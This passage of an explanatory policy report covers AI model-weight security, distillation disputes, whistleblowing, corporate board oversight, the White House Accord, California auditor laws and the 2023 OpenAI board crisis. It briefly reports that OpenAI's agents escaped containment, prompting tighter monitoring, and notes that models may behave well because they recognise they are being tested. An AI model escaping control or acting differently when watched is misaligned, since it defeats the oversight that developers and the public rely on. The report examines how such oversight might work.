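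Thieves would face few restraints. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, warns that the Chinese government could rapidly adapt stolen American weights for its own purposes. But China already has capable developers, so a theft would add only the difference in capability between their best model and the stolen one. A criminal group would gain the difference between the stolen model and the best one it can download. Either gain may be larger than public comparisons suggest, because a thief inside a company's network could take a model that the company has not released.

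Stealing a leading developer's model weights would probably erase its lead only temporarily. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. An American developer could use part of such a lead for testing and still release first. A rival that stole its weights would catch up in that generation of models, but without enough computing power to train the next, it would fall behind again unless it kept stealing. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

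A lead also only gives a company the chance to be careful. It may spend the extra months on new products instead.

The argument about slowdowns is harder to test because no such agreement exists. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work). Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If C is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If C is lower and the states are nearly level, both race. If one is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

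The model does not include theft, but its numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose the loser gets nothing, luck plays no part and the leader has paused. A laggard too far behind to overtake gains nothing by racing. If it steals the leader's weights and gets close enough to win, racing gives it an 85% chance of winning and a 15% chance of catastrophe. It will then break the pause unless it considers a catastrophe at least 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as bad as winning is good.

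Theft could also let a state advance during a slowdown without a large training run that others might notice. However, the security measures that prevent theft can hide cheating, because a rival cannot tell whether a sealed data centre has stopped training. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. A lasting slowdown would therefore need inspections as well as strong security.

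### Theft in simulated races

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, that are all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that took almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. A specialist in structured interviewing asked the three senior facilitators what patterns recurred across the games.

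Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time. They sometimes agreed to slow down and focus on safety, but even then they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common.

These games show that people who think through an AI race see theft as an obvious move. They are much weaker evidence of how often real theft would succeed, because the rules determine what spies can achieve and players don't risk prison. The findings are also the facilitators' judgements of what recurred, and the facilitators run the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

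If better security stops a state from catching up by stealing, that state might be more tempted to use force. In the games, when races split the players into national blocs, the losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The facilitators say that running the games made them significantly more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

### How many months security buys

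Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models limit how much risk better security can remove, because a company that guards its own model perfectly cannot stop another developer from releasing a similar one.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports hacking tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There it got as far as a Claude model released nearly seven months before it. The network had no active defenders, so these results do not show how well the model would do against a well-protected company.

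The table adds two estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and two from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
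| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Open-weight models lag further behind on private tests, which suggests that public tests overstate their abilities, perhaps because developers can prepare for those tests. But all the estimates put the lag at less than a year. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, so the lag may have shortened.

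Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, for example, in April 2026 and expected other companies to have similar models in six to 18 months. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. GLM-5.3 is also the open-weight model that Epoch AI's October estimate is based on. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would therefore have been about six months ahead of anyone who waited for a free model.

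How much risk a six-month delay removes depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose that thieves would otherwise have got the model at once, and that misuse is equally likely in every month until defences are ready. A six-month delay then removes a quarter of the danger if defenders need two years, and three quarters if they need eight months. This calculation overstates the benefit of security in one respect, because an open release puts the model in far more hands than most thefts would, so the months that remain could be more dangerous than the ones security removed.

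Defenders can also waste the time they gain. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Getting software fixes to users faster would therefore make each month of delay more valuable. Biological defences generally take longer to build, so a few months of delay would remove a smaller share of the biological risk.

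The lag may widen. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba, a major publisher of open-weight models, has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. It also expects frontier developers to speed up their own research by running more of the best AI systems than their competitors can. If the lag does widen, security will provide more time.

### Copying a model through its answers

Protecting a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, and said the company redirected its efforts to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In June,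 Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026).

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model (The Insider, *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*). In a September advisory, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). OpenAI then linked more than 15,000 users to a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and attributed the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot.

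China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and accused Washington of double standards because American companies also use distillation (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. Caixin Global reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse a standard technique with unauthorised copying.

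Outsiders have little evidence to settle the dispute. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers quickly called the claim about Kimi K3 unproven. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found in a statistical analysis that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is some evidence for the claim, but a model could also pick up the habit from Claude's answers on public websites. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no independently published server logs or training data have confirmed the latest allegations, which concern OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

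Even a successful distillation campaign copies a model imperfectly. In Epoch AI's comparison, DeepSeek's R1 model answered 71.5% of a set of hard science questions correctly, while a copy with 32 billion parameters got 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion got 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't eliminate it. Kratsios has also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

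Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic said early evidence showed that its new safeguards had cut copiers' data collection by 90% to 99%. But anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. One company's safeguards may therefore do little unless the others match them. This is a good reason for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to share information about distillation attempts, as they have done through the Frontier Model Forum since April.

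Protecting a model's weights matters most before release. Outsiders cannot yet query the model to distil it, so theft is the main way to get its abilities. After release, checking customers' identities may delay imitators more than adding another layer of security around the weights.

### Threats from inside

Defences against outsiders do not stop a developer from misusing its own model. An executive who wanted to use an unreleased model for hacking or political manipulation would not need to steal it. Requiring two people to approve sensitive uses could help, but only if senior managers cannot override the requirement.

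Security must also contain a misbehaving model. After its agents escaped in July, OpenAI tightened network restrictions, expanded monitoring and temporarily paused some training and testing of its most capable models with tools, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*. Some of these measures also hinder theft, but spending on them could reduce the risk of losing control of a model even if open-weight models soon made theft pointless.

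### What security costs

A major drawback of stricter security is slower research, which can use up the lead that security is meant to protect. A company that works 10% more slowly loses about 1.2 months of progress in a year. If extreme isolation slowed it by 40%, it would lose nearly five months, which is roughly how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Security that strict makes sense only if theft is likely, or if the stolen model would be far ahead of anything public. A rule for all American developers would stop them from losing ground to one another, but foreign rivals could still gain on them.

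Security also concentrates power. If a few firms or one government hold the strongest models and nobody can copy them, everyone else depends on those few to behave well. CSET wants the public to know who has access to AI abilities, such as hacking and military strategy, that could help individuals consolidate power. Open-weight models counteract this concentration, and AISI adds that some safety research needs direct access to weights. But publishing a dangerous model is a drastic remedy, because its developer can never withdraw it.

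The secrecy that comes with security makes companies' claims harder to check. An evaluator may not see the system it is supposed to judge, and a court can consider only the evidence brought to it. In the distillation dispute, for example, a lawsuit would probably force the accusers to show their records to the other side, but a Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies have preferred lobbying because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The accusers also have a reason to withhold some evidence, because publishing every detection method would help copiers evade detection. An independent examiner could still inspect the records and publish a conclusion.

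### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality rules can also discourage employees from talking to the people meant to check a company. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over their handling of sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

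Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to this kind of work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' letter says Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

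OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company denied the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not say publicly what the breach was.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since a well-meaning employee can still expose a secret, and a company that ignored its own access rules would be easy to steal from. But an unexplained dismissal can frighten colleagues even if it was fair. The three researchers said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and anyone whose job involves METR could reasonably wonder what now counts as saying too much.

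OpenAI's written policy leaves room for this confusion. The January 2026 version forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, and lets staff go to regulators, police or legislators without telling the company first. It also lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as a violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible*. A private evaluator such as METR is not a public authority, even when OpenAI has invited it in. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, because it protects warnings to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues but does not mention outside evaluators.

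### Keeping secrets under scrutiny

Developers could allow outside scrutiny while protecting their secrets by having vetted evaluators work on site, using the developer's own computers, and publish their conclusions without taking away weights or methods. OpenAI tried a version of this by giving METR and Redwood Research access to its offices for six days, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). In its statement on firing three safety researchers, the company said it was committed to "embedding external assessors" and was finalising contracts with them (full text in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

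Each evaluator is another person whom a spy could bribe or trick, so a developer has good reason to limit their number and log what they do. It has less justification for controlling their conclusions. Evaluators who depend on the company for their next invitation may already hesitate to publish bad news. A contract could let the company remove specific technical secrets from a report but not change the findings, with an independent person settling disputes over removals.

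CSET proposes that a government body such as CAISI receive sensitive information and pass it to agencies that can use it. For example, if an evaluator found that a model had become much better at hacking, the body could alert the Department of Homeland Security without publishing the details. CSET also wants a secure line for employees to tell the government if a company is breaking its commitments, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. But it warns against leaving everything to officials, because excessive government secrecy could cause mistrust between countries and keep civil society from responding.

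None of these channels will work well if employees are unsure when they may use them. Before an investigation starts, a developer could give its staff and the evaluators the same written list of what they may discuss, and name someone who can quickly answer questions about unclear cases. If it later punished an employee for breaking those rules, it could give the reasons in writing and let a vetted outsider see the evidence. That would keep the company's secrets from the public while giving the employee a way to challenge the decision.

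## What can a company's board do about extreme risk?

Directors have a legal right to the company's records, while outside evaluators see confidential information only on terms the developer sets. As a board, directors can also dismiss the chief executive or stop a product. But they may not hear about a danger in time, and the law gives them little reason to put the public's interests ahead of the company's.

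### What a board is and what it controls

A board of directors is a group of often around ten people who are legally responsible for running a company. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who leave daily work to executives and meet several times a year to set strategy, approve large decisions and check results. They decide by majority vote, so one worried director can object to a release but cannot stop it alone. US stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but exempt companies that one shareholder controls.

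Directors can hire and dismiss the chief executive, so an executive who wants to keep the job has to take their concerns seriously on any subject. They also set executives' pay, which can reward careful testing or fast releases. They can reserve decisions for themselves, such as releasing a model, starting a very large training run or weakening the company's safety framework. To get information, a board can question employees or hire its own experts, and under Delaware law a director may inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job.

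A controlling shareholder can greatly weaken these powers. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, for example, so directors who blocked a model against his wishes could lose their seats. Employees and investors can also side with a chief executive against the board, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

### What the law demands of directors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors must do. These directors owe fiduciary duties, the duties of people who look after someone else's property. They must inform themselves before deciding and act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves.

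Courts rarely second-guess directors who did both. A board that delays a model for six months because of a worrying test result is therefore unlikely to lose a shareholder lawsuit over the delay. But the same protection covers a board that studies the same result and releases the model anyway.

Directors can also be liable for failing to monitor the company. This duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after employees broke the law on payments to doctors who referred patients. The Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the state's Supreme Court held that directors are liable if they made no real attempt to create a reporting system, or created one and then consciously ignored it. Carelessness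 is not enough, and shareholders rarely win these cases.

The complaint in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) met this test. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and the company recalled everything, halted production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. The shareholder who sued alleged that managers had received repeated reports of contamination, while the board's minutes recorded only good news. The shareholder also alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring executives to report on it.

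The Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical" for such a company and let the case proceed. Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had followed food regulations and undergone inspections, but the court said this did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor safety. The parties later settled for $60 million, so no trial tested the allegations.

If an ice cream maker's board must have a way to learn about listeria, a frontier developer's board should have a way to learn about dangerous capabilities and escaped agents. But the duty is procedural, so a committee that reads a quarterly safety report would probably satisfy it, even if the committee then accepted a level of risk that most people would find appalling.

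Delaware courts have also applied the duty mainly to lawbreaking. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to monitor the bank's exposure to bad mortgages, which it treated as ordinary business risk. Much dangerous AI development is legal, so directors could argue that its risks are ordinary business risks too. State AI laws weaken that argument. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so directors who knowingly ignored a violation would be ignoring a breach of the law. The risk of personal liability could matter more to directors than the law's $1 million fine.

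### Losses that fall on other people

Shareholders bring oversight cases on the company's behalf, and the company receives any damages, so the families of people who died after eating Blue Bell ice cream could not win compensation through such a case. They would have needed a different claim, such as one for selling a dangerous product.

An extreme accident can do far more damage than a company's shareholders stand to lose. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could add $1 billion to its value by releasing a model now instead of testing it for three more months. Suppose also that the early release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice the gain. But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is about $100 million. On average, the early release leaves them about $900 million better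 off, even though it leaves the world as a whole worse off.

Many shareholders own a little of every large company, so a catastrophe would hurt their other investments too. A Meta shareholder argued in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* that directors should take this into account. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company.

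This is partly different in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. In the example above, they could count the full $2 billion of expected damage and delay the release without having to argue that the delay would benefit shareholders.

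The public cannot enforce this balance, because under Delaware law directors of such a company owe no duty to outsiders with an interest in its purpose or conduct. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Directors also meet their duty if they were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved the decision. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but the report does not need an outside audit. This legal form is therefore most useful to a board that already wants to be careful.

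### Getting bad news to the board

Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on management for most of what they know about the company. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) warns that executives may tell directors what they want to hear. Most proposals for stronger boards try to give directors another source of information.

A board can set up a **risk committee**, a few directors who study safety in more depth than the full board has time for. The committee could meet monthly, hire its own advisers and require executives to report any breach of the safety framework within a day. It can fail if its members see only slides prepared by management, or if the other directors assume the committee has dealt with safety and stop asking about it.

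A **chief risk officer** is a senior executive responsible for tracking all of a company's risks. Without one, a hacking team and a biology team might each accept a small risk while nobody adds them up. But this officer usually works for the chief executive, who may not want to hear that a launch should wait. Requiring the board's consent to dismiss the officer would help. Officers also have a legal reason to speak up, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that they owe a duty of oversight within their own areas.

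**Internal audit** is a team that checks whether a company's risk management works. It is separate from senior management and reports directly to the board. Its head tells directors how far they can trust the risk estimates they get from the chief risk officer.

Most listed companies organize these roles using the "three lines" model, which is particularly popular in finance. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new AI model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The first line is the researchers and product staff, who build the model, test it and remain responsible for the risk. They report that the model could not complete the test task. The second line is risk specialists, who advise the researchers and challenge their work. They object that the model had too little time and demand another attempt. The third line is internal audit, which finds that nobody tested a version without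 safeguards, as a thief would have, and tells the board.

Schuett suggests several other jobs for the third line. Auditors could examine how a company chooses its tests and ask the Frontier Model Forum what other developers test for. They could sit in on discussions of the results, because the people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. They could commission a practice attack on the company's security, or check whether staff follow the safety framework in substance or only formally. Employees could also bring them concerns without taking secrets outside the company. An audit team that talked to both researchers and leaders might have noticed the warning signs that OpenAI missed in May 2026.

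Senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent internal auditors. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so Schuett recommends hiring people from each field and training them. A board can also lose track when it receives too many separate reports, or believe that a safety framework works because nobody has told it that parts were never put into practice.

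Audits can also delay a release by weeks or months. Schuett replies that haste is expensive, citing the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price, worth about $100 billion, after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. This argument is weak when applied to extreme risks. Investors saw Bard's mistakes immediately, but they may not see that a model can help with a biological weapon until someone has used it.

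**Directors with technical knowledge** can ask better questions. They might know, for instance, that a model can behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. But many people with this knowledge have worked for AI companies, invested in them or hope to do so, which makes it harder for them to be independent. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, and if only one director is an expert, the others may defer to that person.

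The most direct reform is to give the board **formal authority to stop a release**, through a rule that no model above a set danger threshold is released until the risk committee has agreed in writing. Boards already have the legal power to stop a release, but using it after executives have announced a launch takes unusual determination. Withholding approval under the rule is much easier. The rule should also cover the largest training runs and internal use, since Anthropic was already using Claude Mythos Preview internally when it announced what the model could do. Even with such a rule, directors may approve any model put to them if they believe a less careful rival will release something similar within weeks.

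### The White House Accord

Six companies publicly committed to several of these arrangements on 29 September 2026, when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

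The Accord is 308 words long and describes four layers of controls and audits. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. The table uses the Accord's wording as quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) and the dates from *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026).

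| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed in December | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
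| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team is independent of the executives it checks |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, who chooses, and when the work must finish |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

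The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Everything in the Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and assigns no agency to check compliance. It also doesn't require companies to publish audit reports, as the National Law Review points out, so the public may have to take the companies' word for the results. A company that lied about its audits could still face a claim under existing law for deceiving customers or investors.

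The board committee has the least firm deadline. In the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, whereas they agreed outright to hire an auditor. A company can hire its auditor at the end of December, a month before the committee first meets, so executives will likely choose the person who is supposed to check them. That auditor will also have had little time to find anything by the end of January.

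AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large developers, argues that the companies promised less than they had publicly demanded from government that same month. This is fair, since Amodei had called for slower development and for evaluators working inside companies. The newsletter also argues that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board-level oversight, which seems overstated. Most of the safety frameworks that SaferAI graded in 2025 contained no commitment to internal audit, although not all of those developers signed the Accord. The companies also promised in December to "form" an internal team, which suggests that not all of them already had one that did this job.

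Supporters see the Accord as a first draft of a law. The Accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could keep the four layers and add what they lack, such as qualifications for auditors, a duty to fix problems and penalties. The National Law Review argues that a requirement for effective, independently tested controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, which new models could quickly make obsolete. Congress could also build on the bipartisan draft bill of June 2026, which proposes third-party audits, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

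AI Central fears that such a law would entrench the six companies, because they would have written rules they already meet, while smaller competitors would have to pay to catch up. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would spare most small firms. The greater danger is probably that legislators will copy the four layers without filling the gaps, giving legal approval to audits that companies can shape as they like.

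### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

The Accord's outside check depends on a very small profession. Its best-known organisations are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and most evaluators are non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR mainly studies what models can do and has described itself as a research organisation, not an auditor. Checking whether a company's controls work is somewhat different, and closer to what accountants do.

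Developers usually choose their own evaluators and sign contracts with them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says this can create a conflict of interest. An evaluator that refuses the company's money and relies on donations still has some conflict, because it needs the company's permission to see unreleased models. A company can also narrow the questions an evaluator examines, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research.

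The best evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, that assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. The result may also not carry over fully to AI, because judging whether a model is safe is far harder than measuring emissions.

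Random assignment would be difficult in frontier AI, where few evaluators have the skills and companies worry about showing secrets to outsiders. A more modest reform would let the independent board committee choose the evaluator, set the fee and receive the report before management can edit it. This would stop executives from dismissing an evaluator over unfavorable findings, though the committee may also want a good result. American law has required something similar for financial audits of listed companies since 2002. A regulator could go further by approving a list of evaluators and charging developers a levy to pay them.

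### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California became the first state to regulate who may audit AI. One of its two new laws, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit" in California, which is an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

Registered auditors must not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They must not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Their reports must describe the audit's limits and how the company should correct any failings.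 The state can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

Legislators weakened one of these protections before passing the law. An earlier draft, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces alongside the final summary, barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor can therefore still be lenient with a developer in the hope of getting a job there soon afterward.

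The other law, SB 813, creates a higher, optional status called "independent verification organization". Applicants must show the state that they have the expertise to assess AI risks and can manage conflicts of interest. The companies they assess may pay them at reasonable market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) also states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

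SB 813 gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq suggests that courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That could encourage careful companies to get audited, but it also gives careless ones a reason to look for the most lenient auditor on the list.

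Earlier versions would have created a state commission on AI safety and, according to a California Assembly analysis, let auditors assess a model against an "advanced safety standard" as well as existing law. Amendments on 24 August removed both provisions. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the changes but still opposed the laws because it feared that California's rules would clash with national and international standards. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national safety requirements.

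Without state standards, an audit mainly shows whether a company obeys existing law. For a frontier developer, that law is largely SB 53, so a company could pass an honest audit by keeping very weak promises.

California Governor Gavin Newsom acted almost immediately to strengthen the system. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, brought forward the deadline for publishing SB 813's criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for opening the register from January 2029 to December 2027. It also asked officials to study whether large developers should have verification organisations working inside their offices.

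That work led to Newsom's November proposals, which would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If legislators also accept the proposed state standards, they will restore much of what they cut from SB 813 in August.

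## How have AI company boards acted when it mattered?

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used the strongest power a board has and dismissed the chief executive, but he was back in the job five days later. No board at a frontier developer is publicly known to have stopped a model that management wanted to release. Boards may have done so privately, but outsiders can judge them only by their formal powers and the few decisions that have become public.

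### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. Microsoft had promised about $13 billion but had no vote in choosing the directors. The six directors included the chief executive, Sam Altman, the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors voted Altman out. Their only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*.

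One of those outside directors, the AI safety researcher Helen Toner, later said in a podcast interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor. The case went to trial in spring 2026. According to Robertson and Lopatto, Toner testified that she wasn't surprised nobody had told her about the launch, because she was used to the board not being very informed.

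In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* cites reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal for this account. If this account is right, the directors had a formal safety process but were misinformed about its results.

The directors got much of their evidence from Altman's colleagues. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" (RTÉ). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)).

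Altman disputes this account. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors gave him little justification for it (Quartz (2026)).

Toner has said that the directors prepared in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. The secrecy helped them complete the vote but left them with no allies afterwards. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. The crisis also cast doubt on employees' plans to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within days, 95% of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned, according to Shibu.

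Even Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied the evidence, changed sides. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, supported Altman's return. Sutskever signed the staff letter and testified in 2026 that he had not wanted the company to be destroyed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about the alleged lack of candour, as *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, another outside director, left the board.

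### A safety board beaten by money, or a badly run dismissal?

Many people concerned about AI risk think that investors and employees with valuable shares defeated a board that was trying to protect the public. Sutskever encouraged this view the day after Altman's dismissal, when he suggested to staff that it had been necessary to ensure that OpenAI's technology benefited all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that some employees took this to mean that the company was moving too fast.

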